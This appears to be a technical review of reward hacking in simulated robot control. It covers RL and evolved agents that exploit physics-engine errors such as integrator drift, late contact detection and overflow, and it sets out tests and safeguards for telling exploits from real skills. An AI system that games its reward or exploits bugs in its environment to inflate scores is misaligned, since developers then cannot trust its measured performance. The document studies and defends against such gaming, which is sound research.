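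The evidence in Singha's paper consists of learning curves. In Walker2d, agents trained with the standard algorithms PPO and SAC reached returns of about 350, compared with the reference return of 110 that Singha had set for stable walking. Singha treats the sharp rise above the reference as a sign that the agents were exploiting the simulated dynamics. The paper reports no measurement of vibration and contains no joint speeds, motor commands, oscillation frequencies or energy records from the trained agents.

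Singha gives two sources for the reference. One is a threshold attributed to a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, which is much older than the paper's version of Walker2d. The other is a separate policy trained with a penalty on joint acceleration. Over 20 training runs, this policy had a mean return of 108.3, with a reported spread of 4.2. For Hopper, the same procedure gave 41.1, and Singha set the reference at 42.

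The agents scored higher than this more restricted reference policy, but they could have done so through vibration, longer steps or better balance. Walking requires a robot to accelerate its joints, so a penalty on acceleration can also suppress a fast but competent gait.

The returns are also surprisingly low. Walker2d's standard reward includes one point for every control step in which the robot stays upright, so a robot that stood still for a full 1,000-step episode would score about 1,000. Under that reward, a robot that moves forward and scores 350 has probably fallen within the first 350 steps, or 2.8 seconds. Singha mentions altered reward signals but gives no reward formula for the MuJoCo tasks. If the experiments used a different reward, readers would need its formula to convert the returns into speeds.

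According to an appendix, Singha manually inspected policies above the thresholds to check that they moved stably and did not exploit high-frequency oscillations. The paper does not report how many policies passed. If any did, a return above the reference cannot be used to test for vibration.

The proposed method kept the Walker2d return near 110, which Singha interprets as avoiding the exploits. But the method reduces the weight of rewards, so the return could also be lower because the agent learned less. The paper's headline result, a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking, comes from a test on a grid of squares with misleading rewards, which doesn't involve MuJoCo's physics.

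The published data therefore neither confirm nor rule out the claim about Hopper and Walker2d. Xie and colleagues observed high-frequency commands in motion imitation, which is better evidence that MuJoCo policies can jitter, but they did not show that the jitter earned reward through numerical errors.

### Twitching swimmers

Clearer accounts of twitching and vibration come from experiments with evolutionary algorithms in other simulators. These algorithms score a collection of designs, keep the best ones, make altered copies and repeat. Like reinforcement learning, they favour behaviour that exploits an error in the physics if it raises the score.

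*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from this field, drawing on the work of more than 50 researchers. Lehman and colleagues chose the anecdotes because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such exploits occur, but it explains several of them in some detail.

The oldest relevant case dates from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Small neural networks set the torques at their joints. When Sims evolved creatures to swim, his simulator at first used a simple Euler integrator, which worked well for ordinary movement but could build up errors when a creature moved quickly. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, gaining energy from these errors and moving through the water at unrealistic speeds.

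Lehman and colleagues do not identify which force the integrator miscalculated. Water drag is one candidate, and it would explain why small parts worked best. Suppose a part with mass $m$ and surface area $A$ experiences a drag force $cAv$ at speed $v$, where $c$ is a constant. An integrator that computes the drag from the old speed gives

$$v_{t+h} = \left(1-\frac{hcA}{m}\right)v_t$$

If $hcA/m$ is greater than 2, drag reverses the part's motion and leaves it moving faster than before. For parts of the same shape and density, $A/m$ is inversely proportional to length, so a part one-tenth as long has one-tenth the maximum stable timestep. If drag grows faster than linearly with speed, rapid twitching lowers this limit further. Error in the forces between linked bodies is another possible cause, since it also grows with speed.

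This is the closest recorded case to a learning agent exploiting an integrator with rapid motor commands. The account identifies the command pattern, the integrator and the resulting energy gain, but it gives no speeds or timestep and was written more than 20 years later.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a separate bug in how the simulator handled collisions. When they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a particular way, the simulator threw them into the air. After such exploits were patched, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that did not violate the laws of physics. Lehman and colleagues do not describe the patches.

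### Soft robots that chose a coarse timestep

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells. Their simulator saved computing time by adjusting the timestep to the robot's body. It used a shorter timestep for robots with more cells, on the assumption that they would be less stable.

Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, for which the simulator used a long timestep. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them upward, which added energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

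A simplified contact shows how the gain depends on the timestep. Suppose a cell of mass $m$ lands at speed $v$ on an undamped spring with natural frequency $\omega$, and crosses the surface just after a step begins. The simulator applies no contact force until the next step, when the cell is already at a depth of $vh$. The spring then contains energy of $\tfrac12 m\omega^2(vh)^2$, although the cell has lost none of its kinetic energy. Even if the simulator calculated the rest of the bounce exactly, the ratio of the cell's final energy to its initial energy would be

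$$\frac{E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}}}=1+(\omega h)^2$$

At $\omega h = 1$, such a landing doubles the energy. With a timestep ten times shorter, it adds at most 1%. If the cell crosses the surface at a random moment during the step, the average gain is a third of these values.

To make movement more realistic, the team increased damping at the ground, raised the minimum number of cells and adjusted the timestep calculation to reduce sinking. The last two changes directly addressed how evolution had obtained a coarse timestep. Lehman and colleagues call the drifting gait surprisingly effective but do not give its speed.

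In this case, the body's design triggered the numerical error, and the vibration came from ground contact. The account does not mention the robots' controllers switching commands rapidly.

### Wiggling, overflow and a genuine use of inertia

In *NERO*, a video game released in 2005, robots evolved while the game was running, and players could place walls around them to teach them to navigate obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a "wiggle" that let them walk straight up the walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, and after they fixed it, the robots walked around the walls. Lehman and colleagues do not report how fast the robots wiggled or how the bug worked, so it could have been a collision-code error unrelated to numerical integration.

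An overflow can also increase a score directly. In 1997, Feldt used simulated evolution to design a controller for stopping planes on an aircraft carrier without putting too much force on the plane, cable or pilot. The controller varied the pressure on two drums attached to the cable that caught the plane. The evolutionary search almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. These controllers generated forces too large for the program to store, and the stored value sometimes wrapped around to zero, which the scoring formula treated as no force.

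In HalfCheetah, the cartwheels produced the high return and the overflow interrupted the simulation, whereas in Feldt's program the overflow itself produced the perfect score. Feldt's controllers also needed only a large command, not a rapidly changing one.

Rapid movement can also solve a task through realistic physics. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm called OSCAR-6, without realising that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm could no longer turn directly toward distant targets. The evolved controllers slowly moved the elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. Repeating this movement brought the arm to the target.

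A real mechanism with friction at its base could turn in a similar way. Friction could hold the base still during the slow movement, and the fast movement could produce enough torque to overcome it. The disabled motor was a bug, and the unusual movement worked around it. Nothing in the account suggests that the simulated inertia was wrong.

### The cases compared

The table covers the cases in which agents exploited the simulation or researchers claimed they did. The last column gives separate ratings for the evidence that the behaviour occurred and the evidence for its cause where the two differ.

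| Case | Engine | Command pattern | Suspected mechanism | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah cartwheels | MuJoCo | Repeated cartwheels | Errors from fast rotation or deep ground contact; motors with no speed limit | Strong for the rolling and overflow; weak for the cause |
| Hide-and-seek box surfing | MuJoCo | Steady push while standing on a box | A propulsive force that works off the ground | Strong; the developers identified the cause |
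| Hide-and-seek ramp removal | MuJoCo | Steady push into a corner at a particular angle | Failure of contact forces in the corner | Good for the behaviour; limited for the cause |
| Hopper and Walker2d | MuJoCo | Joint vibration, asserted but not measured | Unspecified errors in the simulated dynamics | Weak; inferred from returns |
| Sims's swimmers | Sims's simulator | Rapid twitching of small body parts | Euler integration error | Moderate; a retrospective account that identifies the integrator |
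| Sims's jumpers | Sims's simulator | Knocking the corners of two body parts together | Error in collision handling | Moderate; a retrospective account |
| Cheney's soft robots | Soft-body simulator with a variable timestep | No rapid commands reported; the body vibrates on the ground | Long timestep allows deep contact, which adds energy | Good; the account explains the cause and the fixes |
| *NERO* robots | Torque | Wiggling against a wall | Unspecified engine bug | Good for the behaviour; limited for the cause |
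| Feldt's aircraft brake | Simulator of an aircraft braking system | Very large braking force | Overflow turns the computed force into zero | Good; the account identifies the faulty calculation |

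## Telling an exploit from a skill

A policy with an odd gait and a high return may be benefiting from an error in the computation, from something the robot model leaves out, or from accurately simulated physics that the designer did not expect. These cases need different remedies, since a shorter timestep won't add a missing motor limit, and a ban on all vibration may rule out a useful gait.

### Three explanations for an odd gait

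The table shows how a numerical artefact, a modelling gap and valid but unwanted physics would each respond to a more accurate solution and to a test on a real robot.

| Explanation | Same policy, more accurate solution | Same policy, real robot | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical artefact | The advantage disappears | The advantage is absent | Energy gained from a contact that the engine detects late |
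| Modelling gap | The advantage remains | The advantage is absent or much smaller | A gait that needs instant torque reversals |
| Valid but unwanted physics | The advantage remains | The advantage remains | A cheetah that slides along on its back |

A single gait can have several of these causes. The spring-mounted limb in the earlier resonance example shook by 2.8° at 30 Hz when simulated with a 10 ms timestep, but by 0.6° in the exact solution, so about a fifth of the simulated shaking was correct and the rest was numerical error.

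### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the reward function used in training, called the proxy, with the true reward function, which expresses what the designer wants. If $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under the two functions, the pair is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

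$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but its reward counts only the attic. The robot therefore earns more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although its owner would rather have those two cleaned.

This condition is easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the set of policies includes every randomised one, a pair of reward functions fails to meet it only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Hackability is a property of the reward functions, so it doesn't show whether a particular trained policy is an exploit.

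*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that applies to a trained policy. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary baseline policy, and reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy then earns less true reward than the baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

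Neither definition separates a bad reward formula from bad physics. For a numerical artefact, the reward formula can stay the same while the environment changes. Let $J_h$ be a policy's mean return at timestep $h$ and $J_0$ its return if the engine solved the equations exactly. An adapted version of the hackability condition is

$$J_h(\pi) < J_h(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_0(\pi) > J_0(\pi')$$

Suppose a rolling cheetah covers 2,500 m at the normal timestep but would cover 100 m in the exact solution, while a running one covers 500 m in both. Timestep error has reversed their ranking. If the roller would instead cover 600 m in the exact solution, it ranks first either way, even though most of its simulated distance is an error. Checking only whether the ranking changes can therefore miss a large artefact.

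Dharna and colleagues distinguish agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment and do things the developers thought impossible. Their examples from combat in the video game StarCraft II include both. Agents rewarded for damaging enemy shields let the shields regenerate so they could damage them again. After the researchers patched this exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator itself. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also lists the exploitation of environment bugs separately from specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal reward but not the intended goal.

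### Vibration can be a real skill

Rapid shaking can move real objects, so an agent that moves this way isn't necessarily exploiting a simulator fault. Vibratory feeders in factories shake small parts along a track, and a vibrating phone can creep across a table.

Rieffel and Mouret's *Adaptive and Resilient Soft Tensegrity Robots* (2018) describes a robot that moves by vibrating. A tensegrity structure consists of rigid struts held in place by a network of elements under tension, which in this robot are springs. Motors on the struts spin off-centre weights, which shake the whole body. A learning algorithm chose the motor speeds by trying them on the physical robot, so the gaits could not have depended on a simulator's errors.

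This shows that a vibrating gait need not be an artefact. Whether a particular simulated robot could move forward by vibrating in reality depends on its motors, springs and feet. The tests below therefore examine what causes the motion rather than how natural it looks.

### Shorten the physics timestep

The most direct test for a numerical artefact is to run the trained policy, without further training, at half and a quarter of the original timestep. For HalfCheetah, these are 5 ms and 2.5 ms, and the frame skip has to rise from 5 to 10 and 20 respectively to keep the control step at 50 ms. Otherwise, the policy would issue commands two or four times as often, which is a different task.

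MuJoCo's refsafe setting can also interfere with a test that halves the timestep. If a modeller sets a contact time constant of 10 ms at a 10 ms timestep, refsafe raises it to 20 ms. At a 5 ms timestep, refsafe allows the original 10 ms, which makes the ground stiffer. Before halving the timestep, the tester should set the time constant to 20 ms, the value that was actually in use.

Comparing individual runs is unreliable because many robots amplify small differences. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, measured this in InvertedDoublePendulum, a MuJoCo task in which a cart balances two linked poles. They ran different software releases with the same model, starting state and commands. After one step, the results differed only by rounding error, at most $2.2\times10^{-16}$. The difference then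 grew tenfold every 32 steps, until some readings differed by about 10.

Changing the timestep creates a much larger initial difference than rounding does. At the same growth rate, a difference of 0.0001 would reach 1 after 128 steps. The tester should therefore compare mean returns over many episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of 500 across episodes, running 100 episodes at each timestep gives the difference between the two means a standard error of about 71 points.

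Testing the policy at two shorter timesteps shows whether its return is converging. For a smooth motion, the error of MuJoCo's single-step integrators is roughly proportional to the timestep. Mean returns of 5,000, 4,400 and 4,100 at the full, half and quarter timesteps would suggest a limit near 3,800, since the second drop is half the first. Returns of 5,000, 900 and 880 would suggest that the policy relied on something that happens only at the longest timestep. Contacts can make the pattern less regular, so it is often worth halving the timestep again.

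A second version of the test avoids most of the amplification. The tester saves the simulation's state just before a suspicious burst of speed, then replays the recorded commands from that state for a few control steps, once with each timestep size. MuJoCo suits this test because it is deterministic and lets a program save and restore the complete state, as its *Computation* chapter explains. If the burst shrinks with smaller timesteps, the time-stepping produced it.

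A shorter timestep does not remove every error in an engine. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated cases where a robot placed a can correctly in a basket and the simulator, NVIDIA's PhysX, then threw it out. A fixed threshold in its collision detection caused PhysX to report a median overlap of 21.5 mm between the can and the thin basket wall when the two were not touching. PhysX then removed the overlap within one 4 ms timestep, which requires a speed of about 5.4 m/s.

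By the same arithmetic, halving the timestep would double that speed. The fault is still a numerical artefact, because it disappears when PhysX calculates the distance more accurately. With a smaller threshold, the affected episodes for one policy fell from 12 in 100 to none.

### Change the integrator

Switching integrators helps identify which force the engine is miscalculating, if the two integrators treat that force differently. Euler, implicit and implicitfast all treat servo stiffness explicitly, so their agreement is not evidence that a stiff servo is simulated accurately. Comparing one of them with RK4 or the discrete integrator is more useful. For errors in the Coriolis forces between linked limbs, the best pair to compare is implicit and implicitfast, because only implicit includes those forces in its correction.

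A physically sound gait can fail the comparison if the discrete integrator's artificial damping stops the robot from hopping on its springs. Repeating the comparison at a shorter timestep resolves this, because all five integrators approach the same solution on smooth motion as the timestep shrinks. If they still disagree, the timestep is still too long or the disagreement has another cause, such as the contact solver.

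When the integrators agree at the original timestep, their errors are probably small or similar. Their agreement is not evidence for or against a modelling gap, because they all solve the same equations.

### Compare energy gained with work done

Motors add mechanical energy to a robot, and friction and damping remove it. If nothing else pushes on the robot, its energy should never rise by more than the motors' work. Over one physics timestep, that work is approximately

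$$W = h\sum_i \tau_i\,\frac{v_{i,t}+v_{i,t+h}}{2}$$

where $\tau_i$ is the motor torque at joint $i$ and $v_i$ is the joint's velocity. The tester adds up $W$ over an interval and subtracts it from the change in energy. A clearly positive remainder is energy without a physical source. A negative remainder is normal.

MuJoCo can report kinetic energy and the potential energy of gravity and passive springs. This readout omits the energy stored in contacts and other constraints. It also omits the energy in a position servo's stiffness, because MuJoCo treats the servo as an actuator. MuJoCo keeps no total of motor work or friction losses. MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter notes that the readout can count stored energy for elastic cables with certain unusual stiffness settings, even though the cable applies no force.

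The missing contact energy is often small. With the default contact settings and 14 kg of robot behind the contact, an overlap of 10 mm stores 1.75 J, about 1% of the robot's kinetic energy at 5 m/s. The tester can avoid the problem by starting and ending each interval while the robot is in the air, when the contact springs store no energy.

The program must also read quantities that all describe the same moment. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that Gymnasium's Reacher task combines updated joint angles with a fingertip position from an earlier stage of the step. The mismatch was only about $6\times10^{-9}$, and an extra call to MuJoCo's mj_forward function removed it. The error could matter in a faster robot, since a body moving at 10 m/s travels 10 cm in a 10 ms timestep.

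Every integrator introduces some energy error, so the tester needs a baseline from the same model with its motors off. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured one for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum task that doesn't use MuJoCo. At its standard timestep of 0.2 s, the energy drifted by 0.36%, enough to hide a 30% error in a link's mass from their energy-based check. At 0.05 s, the drift was about 850 times smaller and the check detected a 0.1% error.

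The calculation can become meaningless when velocity changes too much within a timestep. In the earlier servo example, the joint alternated between +4 and −4 rad/s at every timestep under a torque of 10 N·m. The motor's power is −40 W if calculated from the velocity at the start of the step, +40 W from the velocity at the end, and zero from the average. When these values disagree so widely, only a shorter timestep can settle the question.

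The energy test also misses a small artificial energy gain if friction removes more energy over the same interval. It does not catch modelling gaps either, because it counts all the work of an ideal motor, including work no real motor could do.

### Inspect the command spectrum

A frequency spectrum shows the strength of the oscillation at each frequency in a recorded signal. For HalfCheetah's motor commands, a strong component near 10 Hz, the highest frequency they can contain, means that the policy often reverses a motor at consecutive control steps.

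Looking for the highest peak is unreliable. Mysore and colleagues report in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the commands of neural networks sometimes spread across the whole spectrum without a distinct peak. They use a smoothness measure that takes account of every component:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the amplitude of the component at frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of components, and $f_s$ is the number of commands per second. A lower value means smoother control. For HalfCheetah, a motor command that reverses fully at every control step has a value of $1/n$, ten times that of a smooth 1 Hz oscillation of the same amplitude.

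The number depends on the length of the recording and the command rate, so it is suited to comparing policies on the same task. A full-strength 10 Hz oscillation on a robot that accepts 200 commands per second would have a tenth of the value it has in HalfCheetah, if both recordings have the same number of frequency components.

The spectrum of the commands doesn't show their effect. A policy can reverse its motors rapidly and gain nothing, and it can exploit a simulator with steady commands, as the box-surfing agents did. To detect a servo that chatters while its target stays constant, the tester needs the spectrum of the torque recorded at every physics timestep. Chatter caused by time-stepping appears there at half the physics rate.

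### Check the motion against hardware limits

A modelling gap often involves a simulated motor that is too fast or too powerful. To check for this, the tester records torque, joint speed and acceleration at every physics timestep and compares them with the data sheet of a real motor and gearbox.

Torque and speed need a joint limit, because an electric motor cannot produce its maximum torque at its top speed. In a simple model, the available torque falls in a straight line from its maximum at standstill to zero at top speed. A motor with a maximum torque of 20 N·m and a top speed of 30 rad/s can deliver at most 150 W. A policy that applies 15 N·m at 20 rad/s stays within the separate limits on torque and speed, but this takes 300 W, and the motor can supply only 6.7 N·m at that speed.

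Reversing a joint takes extra torque because a real motor must also reverse its own rotor. MuJoCo represents the rotor's inertia as armature. With an armature of 0.005 kg·m², reversing a joint from −10 to +10 rad/s in 10 ms takes 10 N·m for the rotor alone. Setting armature to zero removes this torque and makes rapid switching artificially easy.

High acceleration is not necessarily a sign of an exploit, since real impacts are sudden too. The simulated value also depends on the timestep. An impact that changes a foot's speed by 1 m/s in one timestep gives an acceleration of 100 m/s² if the timestep is 10 ms and 200 m/s² if it is 5 ms. An average over a fixed interval, such as 20 ms, is easier to compare with sensor readings from a real robot.

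The chosen hardware could not reproduce a motion that exceeds its limits, but the integrator may still have computed that motion correctly, because an ideal motor can exceed the same limits in an exact solution. For a benchmark robot with no physical counterpart, the tester has to choose a plausible motor, and the result depends on that choice.

### Run the policy in another engine

In a sim-to-sim test, the policy controls the same robot in a second physics engine. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's simulator for parallel training. They then ran the policy in MuJoCo while varying friction, mass, pushes and armature. None of the reported runs failed. The robot followed linear velocity commands about as well as in Isaac Gym, but its error in turning speed was larger, usually by a factor of two to three.

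The armature result shows how hard such tests can be to interpret. The policy was trained in Isaac Gym with zero armature, and D'Elia and colleagues report that zero armature "causes failure" in MuJoCo. The same policy worked in MuJoCo with more realistic armatures of 0.002 and 0.005 kg·m². Because the policy did not depend on a rotor with no inertia, its failure at zero armature is poor evidence of an exploit.

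D'Elia and colleagues do not explain the failure, but numerical instability is a plausible cause. A light joint under a stiff servo has a high natural frequency, and adding armature lowers it. For a foot with an inertia of 0.001 kg·m² and a servo stiffness of 30 N·m per radian, an armature of 0.005 kg·m² reduces the natural frequency from 173 to 71 rad/s.

Confirming a small difference between engines also requires repeated runs. Two rows of the SKooP results appear to use identical settings, but the squared error in turning speed in Isaac Gym is 0.17 in one and 0.23 in the other.

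The second engine should differ from MuJoCo in whichever component the tester suspects is being exploited. Newton can use MuJoCo's solver, and DART shares MuJoCo's default integrator, so a test in either engine could repeat some of MuJoCo's errors.

Contact settings can matter as much as the choice of engine. Zhou and colleagues placed a can at 300 positions in a basket and let each engine respond to the overlaps. The can flew out in 91% of cases in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo. When they shortened MuJoCo's contact time constant from 20 to 8 ms, its ejection rate rose to 42%. A policy that fails in a second engine depends on something that differs between the two, but the failure alone does not show which engine is closer to reality.

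### Run the policy on a real robot

A hardware test can settle whether a motion is physically possible. The tester starts with reduced torque and a safety harness, then compares the robot's speed, joint motion and power consumption with the simulated values. If the robot moves forward by vibrating, as the simulation predicted, vibration is a real skill for that machine.

Partial success on hardware should be quantified by comparing the robot's performance with the simulation. A robot that moves at 0.1 m/s when the simulation predicted 1 m/s has a real gait, but most of its simulated speed came from an artefact or a modelling gap. The hardware test cannot separate those two explanations, so the timestep test is still needed. Outright failure is also ambiguous, since sensor noise, communication delays or a loose foot can make a sound policy fail.

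Tests on a real robot can also help decide between simulations. Zhou and colleagues ranked five robot-control models in PhysX and on a real robot. The rankings matched only after the team corrected the collision threshold.

### When a sound policy fails

A policy's return can fall at a shorter timestep even if the policy never exploited a simulation error. Training may have fitted its commands too closely to the joints' resonant frequencies at the original timestep. Changing the timestep shifts those frequencies, so the policy could stumble even if the same gait would work at the correct frequency.

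A control experiment helps detect such brittleness. If changing a limb's mass by 1% lowers the return as much as halving the timestep does, the policy is fragile in general, and the drop in return at the smaller timestep is weak evidence of an artefact.

Retraining at the shorter timestep is more informative. The tester continues training from the old policy, keeps the control step the same, and repeats this with several random seeds. If the policy soon regains its return with a similar gait, it probably failed at first because it was brittle. If the return stays low, or training moves to a different gait, the old gait's advantage probably came from the longer timestep. At a quarter of the timestep, each control step needs four times as many physics calculations.

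Training from scratch is a weaker test of whether a gait is possible, because the algorithm may fail to find it, as one version of population-based training failed to find HalfCheetah's cartwheels.

The change can also make the task harder. Zhou and colleagues limited how fast PhysX could separate overlapping objects, which prevented the can from flying out. When they kept the limit on for whole episodes, one policy's success at placing an object in a basket fell from 90% to 50%, although only two of its 20 original episodes had contained an artefact. For a cleaner comparison, they replayed the recorded commands and applied the limit only from 0.1 s before each artefact to 0.2 s after it. The same brief limit changed no outcome in 133 episodes without artefacts.

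The replays also showed that artefacts can help a policy. On five container tasks, 10 of one policy's 19 successes with an artefact became failures when replayed, and 21 of its 40 failures with an artefact became successes. But the policy may not have learned to cause the artefacts, because the benchmark's scripted demonstrations triggered them too. An artefact is evidence of a learned exploit only if training made the policy trigger it more often or gain more from it.

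### What is missing for the cartwheeling HalfCheetah

Zhang and colleagues reported the cartwheeling agents' returns and the simulator's failure, but no results from a shorter timestep, another integrator, an energy balance or a second engine. They also didn't report command spectra, joint speeds or motor power. The published returns allow only a partial check, against hardware limits. A return of 50,000 implies a speed of about 50 m/s, which is implausible for a legged robot. Testing the behavior on hardware would require building a HalfCheetah.

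Skalse and colleagues cite the cartwheels as an example of better optimisation suddenly producing a new kind of behaviour. They add no evidence about the numerical cause.

A rerun should use a timestep well below a quarter of the original 10 ms. At the estimated spin of 100 rad/s, the body would still turn 14° per step at 2.5 ms, compared with about 6° at 1 ms. The tester should start with short replays from saved states, because the agents planned with neural networks trained on physics simulated at 10 ms timesteps. At another timestep, those networks would predict the motion less accurately, which alone could make the agent fail.

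Comparing the implicit and implicitfast integrators would help isolate errors from fast-moving limbs. Gyroscopic error from tumbling should not matter here, because HalfCheetah moves in a plane and spins about only one axis. If HalfCheetah ran at the same speed under both integrators but much more slowly with a shorter timestep, late detection of ground contact would become the more likely explanation.

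An energy balance is necessary because speed alone does not prove that the simulation created energy. A 14 kg robot moving at 50 m/s has 17,500 J of kinetic energy from its forward motion. Six motors that each averaged 50 N·m at 10 rad/s would supply that in about six seconds, ignoring losses. With no speed limit on the motors, the cartwheel could therefore result largely from that gap in the model.

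### Automated searches for engine faults

Researchers can also test a physics engine before training a policy in it. One way is fuzzing, which means running a program on many varied inputs to provoke errors. In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) fuzzed four engines (Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble), but not MuJoCo. Their tool alters the starting positions and velocities of a simulated system and checks whether the results obey basic physical rules.

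One rule PhyFu checks is that two different starting states under the same forces must not reach the same final state. Another concerns the gradients that physics engines calculate, which describe how the final state changes with the starting state. PhyFu shifts the starting state slightly and follows the gradients back, which should recover the original final state if the gradients are correct. In about 20 days of testing, PhyFu found 5,932 inputs that led to incorrect results and more than 20 that caused crashes.

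PhyFu would miss many of the errors that matter for a legged robot. Its rules assume a system without friction or chaos, but walking needs friction. Its rule that different starting states must lead to different final states would also miss artificial energy. Explicit Euler adds energy to a frictionless spring at every step, yet it would still pass this test.

*Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) introduces PhysicsBench, a collection of physics failures from various applications, and argues that existing methods lack a comprehensive way to find complex failures that appear only while the software runs.

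Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael use known physical relations, such as a fixed link length or conserved energy, to identify which part of a simulator is wrong. With noise-free recordings, their method located all 15 faults they deliberately introduced into two simple tasks. It found no relations to check in Hopper or HalfCheetah, and they list locomotion with many contacts as outside its scope.

Zhou and colleagues' tool, SimuGuard, monitors contacts while a policy runs. It flags an object that starts to move quickly after a contact when neither gravity nor the robot's push explains its speed. In one task, it flagged a can that gained 2.4 J of energy while the robot wasn't touching it. Engineers reviewed 40 flagged events from the same task and judged 37 physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked were real artefacts, so a person still has to review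 the flags.

SimuGuard found 2 artefacts in 400 episodes of one MuJoCo benchmark and 5 in 300 episodes of another, with no object moving faster than 1.6 m/s. Both benchmarks test robot arms that handle household objects, so the low rates may not apply to a legged robot that is trained to move as fast as possible and strikes the ground at high speed.

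## Safeguards in the simulator, the actuators and the episode rules

A more accurate simulation reduces numerical artefacts, and a more realistic robot model reduces modelling gaps. Some errors will remain after both fixes, so a task also needs rules that limit how much reward a policy can earn from them.

### Shorten the timestep but keep the control step

MuJoCo's documentation describes the timestep, $h$, as perhaps the "single most important parameter", and adds that the right range depends on the model. A practical way to choose it is to start from the robot's highest natural frequency, $\omega$. Stability requires $\omega h < 2$, but keeping $\omega h$ below 0.5 also holds the frequency error to about 1%. For the 316 rad/s servo in the earlier example, this lowers the timestep limit from 6.3 ms to 1.6 ms. Hard landings and fast rotation may need an even shorter timestep, because their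 errors grow with speed.

Halving the timestep doubles the physics computation but doesn't always double the training time. In two tasks that Zakka and colleagues trained from camera images, physics, rendering and running the policy together took 9% and 43% of the total time, and updating the neural networks took the rest. Doubling the physics work would therefore lengthen training by less than those percentages. Policies that learn from joint positions and velocities use smaller networks, so physics usually takes a larger share of their training time.

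As in the timestep test, the frame skip has to rise to keep the control step unchanged. For HalfCheetah the options are:

| Physics timestep | Frame skip | Control step | Fastest full reversal | Length of 1,000 control steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 5 | 50 ms | 10 Hz | 50 s |
| 2.5 ms | 5 | 12.5 ms | 40 Hz | 12.5 s |
| 2.5 ms | 20 | 50 ms | 10 Hz | 50 s |

If the frame skip stays at 5, the policy can switch its motors four times as fast. With a discount factor of 0.99 per control step, training also gives less weight to later rewards, because 100 control steps now cover 1.25 seconds instead of 5. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, warn that although a small time step usually improves accuracy, it can also produce artificially rapid commands, because reward maximisation tends toward bang-bang control.

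### Match the integrator to the unstable force

For most models, implicitfast is the sensible default, and it takes about as much compute as Euler. A stiff servo that diverges with implicitfast needs a shorter timestep, a lower stiffness or the discrete integrator.

MuJoCo's developers recommend the discrete integrator when stiff springs, position servos or strong damping interact with contacts. It avoids a separate matrix factorisation that the other implicit methods need, but the contact solver then has to handle the servo and tendon terms. Its main drawback is that it adds artificial damping, with a ratio of roughly $\omega h/2$ for natural frequency $\omega$ and timestep $h$. A leg spring with a natural frequency of 50 rad/s gains a damping ratio of about 0.125 at a 5 ms timestep. Reducing that to 0.02 requires a timestep of 0.8 ms, and implicitfast would also be stable at that timestep.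 The discrete integrator is therefore a better choice for a stiff servo that shouldn't oscillate than for a spring that stores energy between steps of a gait. Contacts also gain damping as the timestep approaches their time constant.

MuJoCo's integrators can change between releases. Version 3.8.1, from May 2026, restricted midpoint integration and disabled it when fluid forces act. This method held external forces constant during a step, which could add energy. The developers later replaced it with the gyroscopic correction that implicitfast now applies to free bodies. An upgrade can therefore remove an exploit or change the motion a policy learned to control, so it helps to record the version and repeat the timestep test after upgrading.

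### Torque limits and torque-speed curves

A torque limit is the simplest actuator safeguard. In the earlier example of a chattering servo, the size of the shaking was proportional to the torque limit, so halving the limit would halve the shaking without stopping it.

Zakka and colleagues trained their robot hand policy for 200 million steps without torque limits, then for another 100 million with limits that matched the hardware. The second stage matters because the first can produce motions that the real motors are too weak to perform. Reda and colleagues similarly advise starting with strong motors and weakening them later.

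A fixed limit still allows full torque at any speed. MuJoCo's technical note on DC motors gives a more realistic rule:

$$\tau = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{K}{R}\,(U - Kv),\; \pm K i_{\max}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the supply voltage, $v$ is the motor's speed, $R$ is its electrical resistance, $K$ is a motor constant and $i_{\max}$ is the maximum current. A spinning motor generates a voltage $Kv$ that opposes the supply, which is why torque falls linearly with speed, as described earlier.

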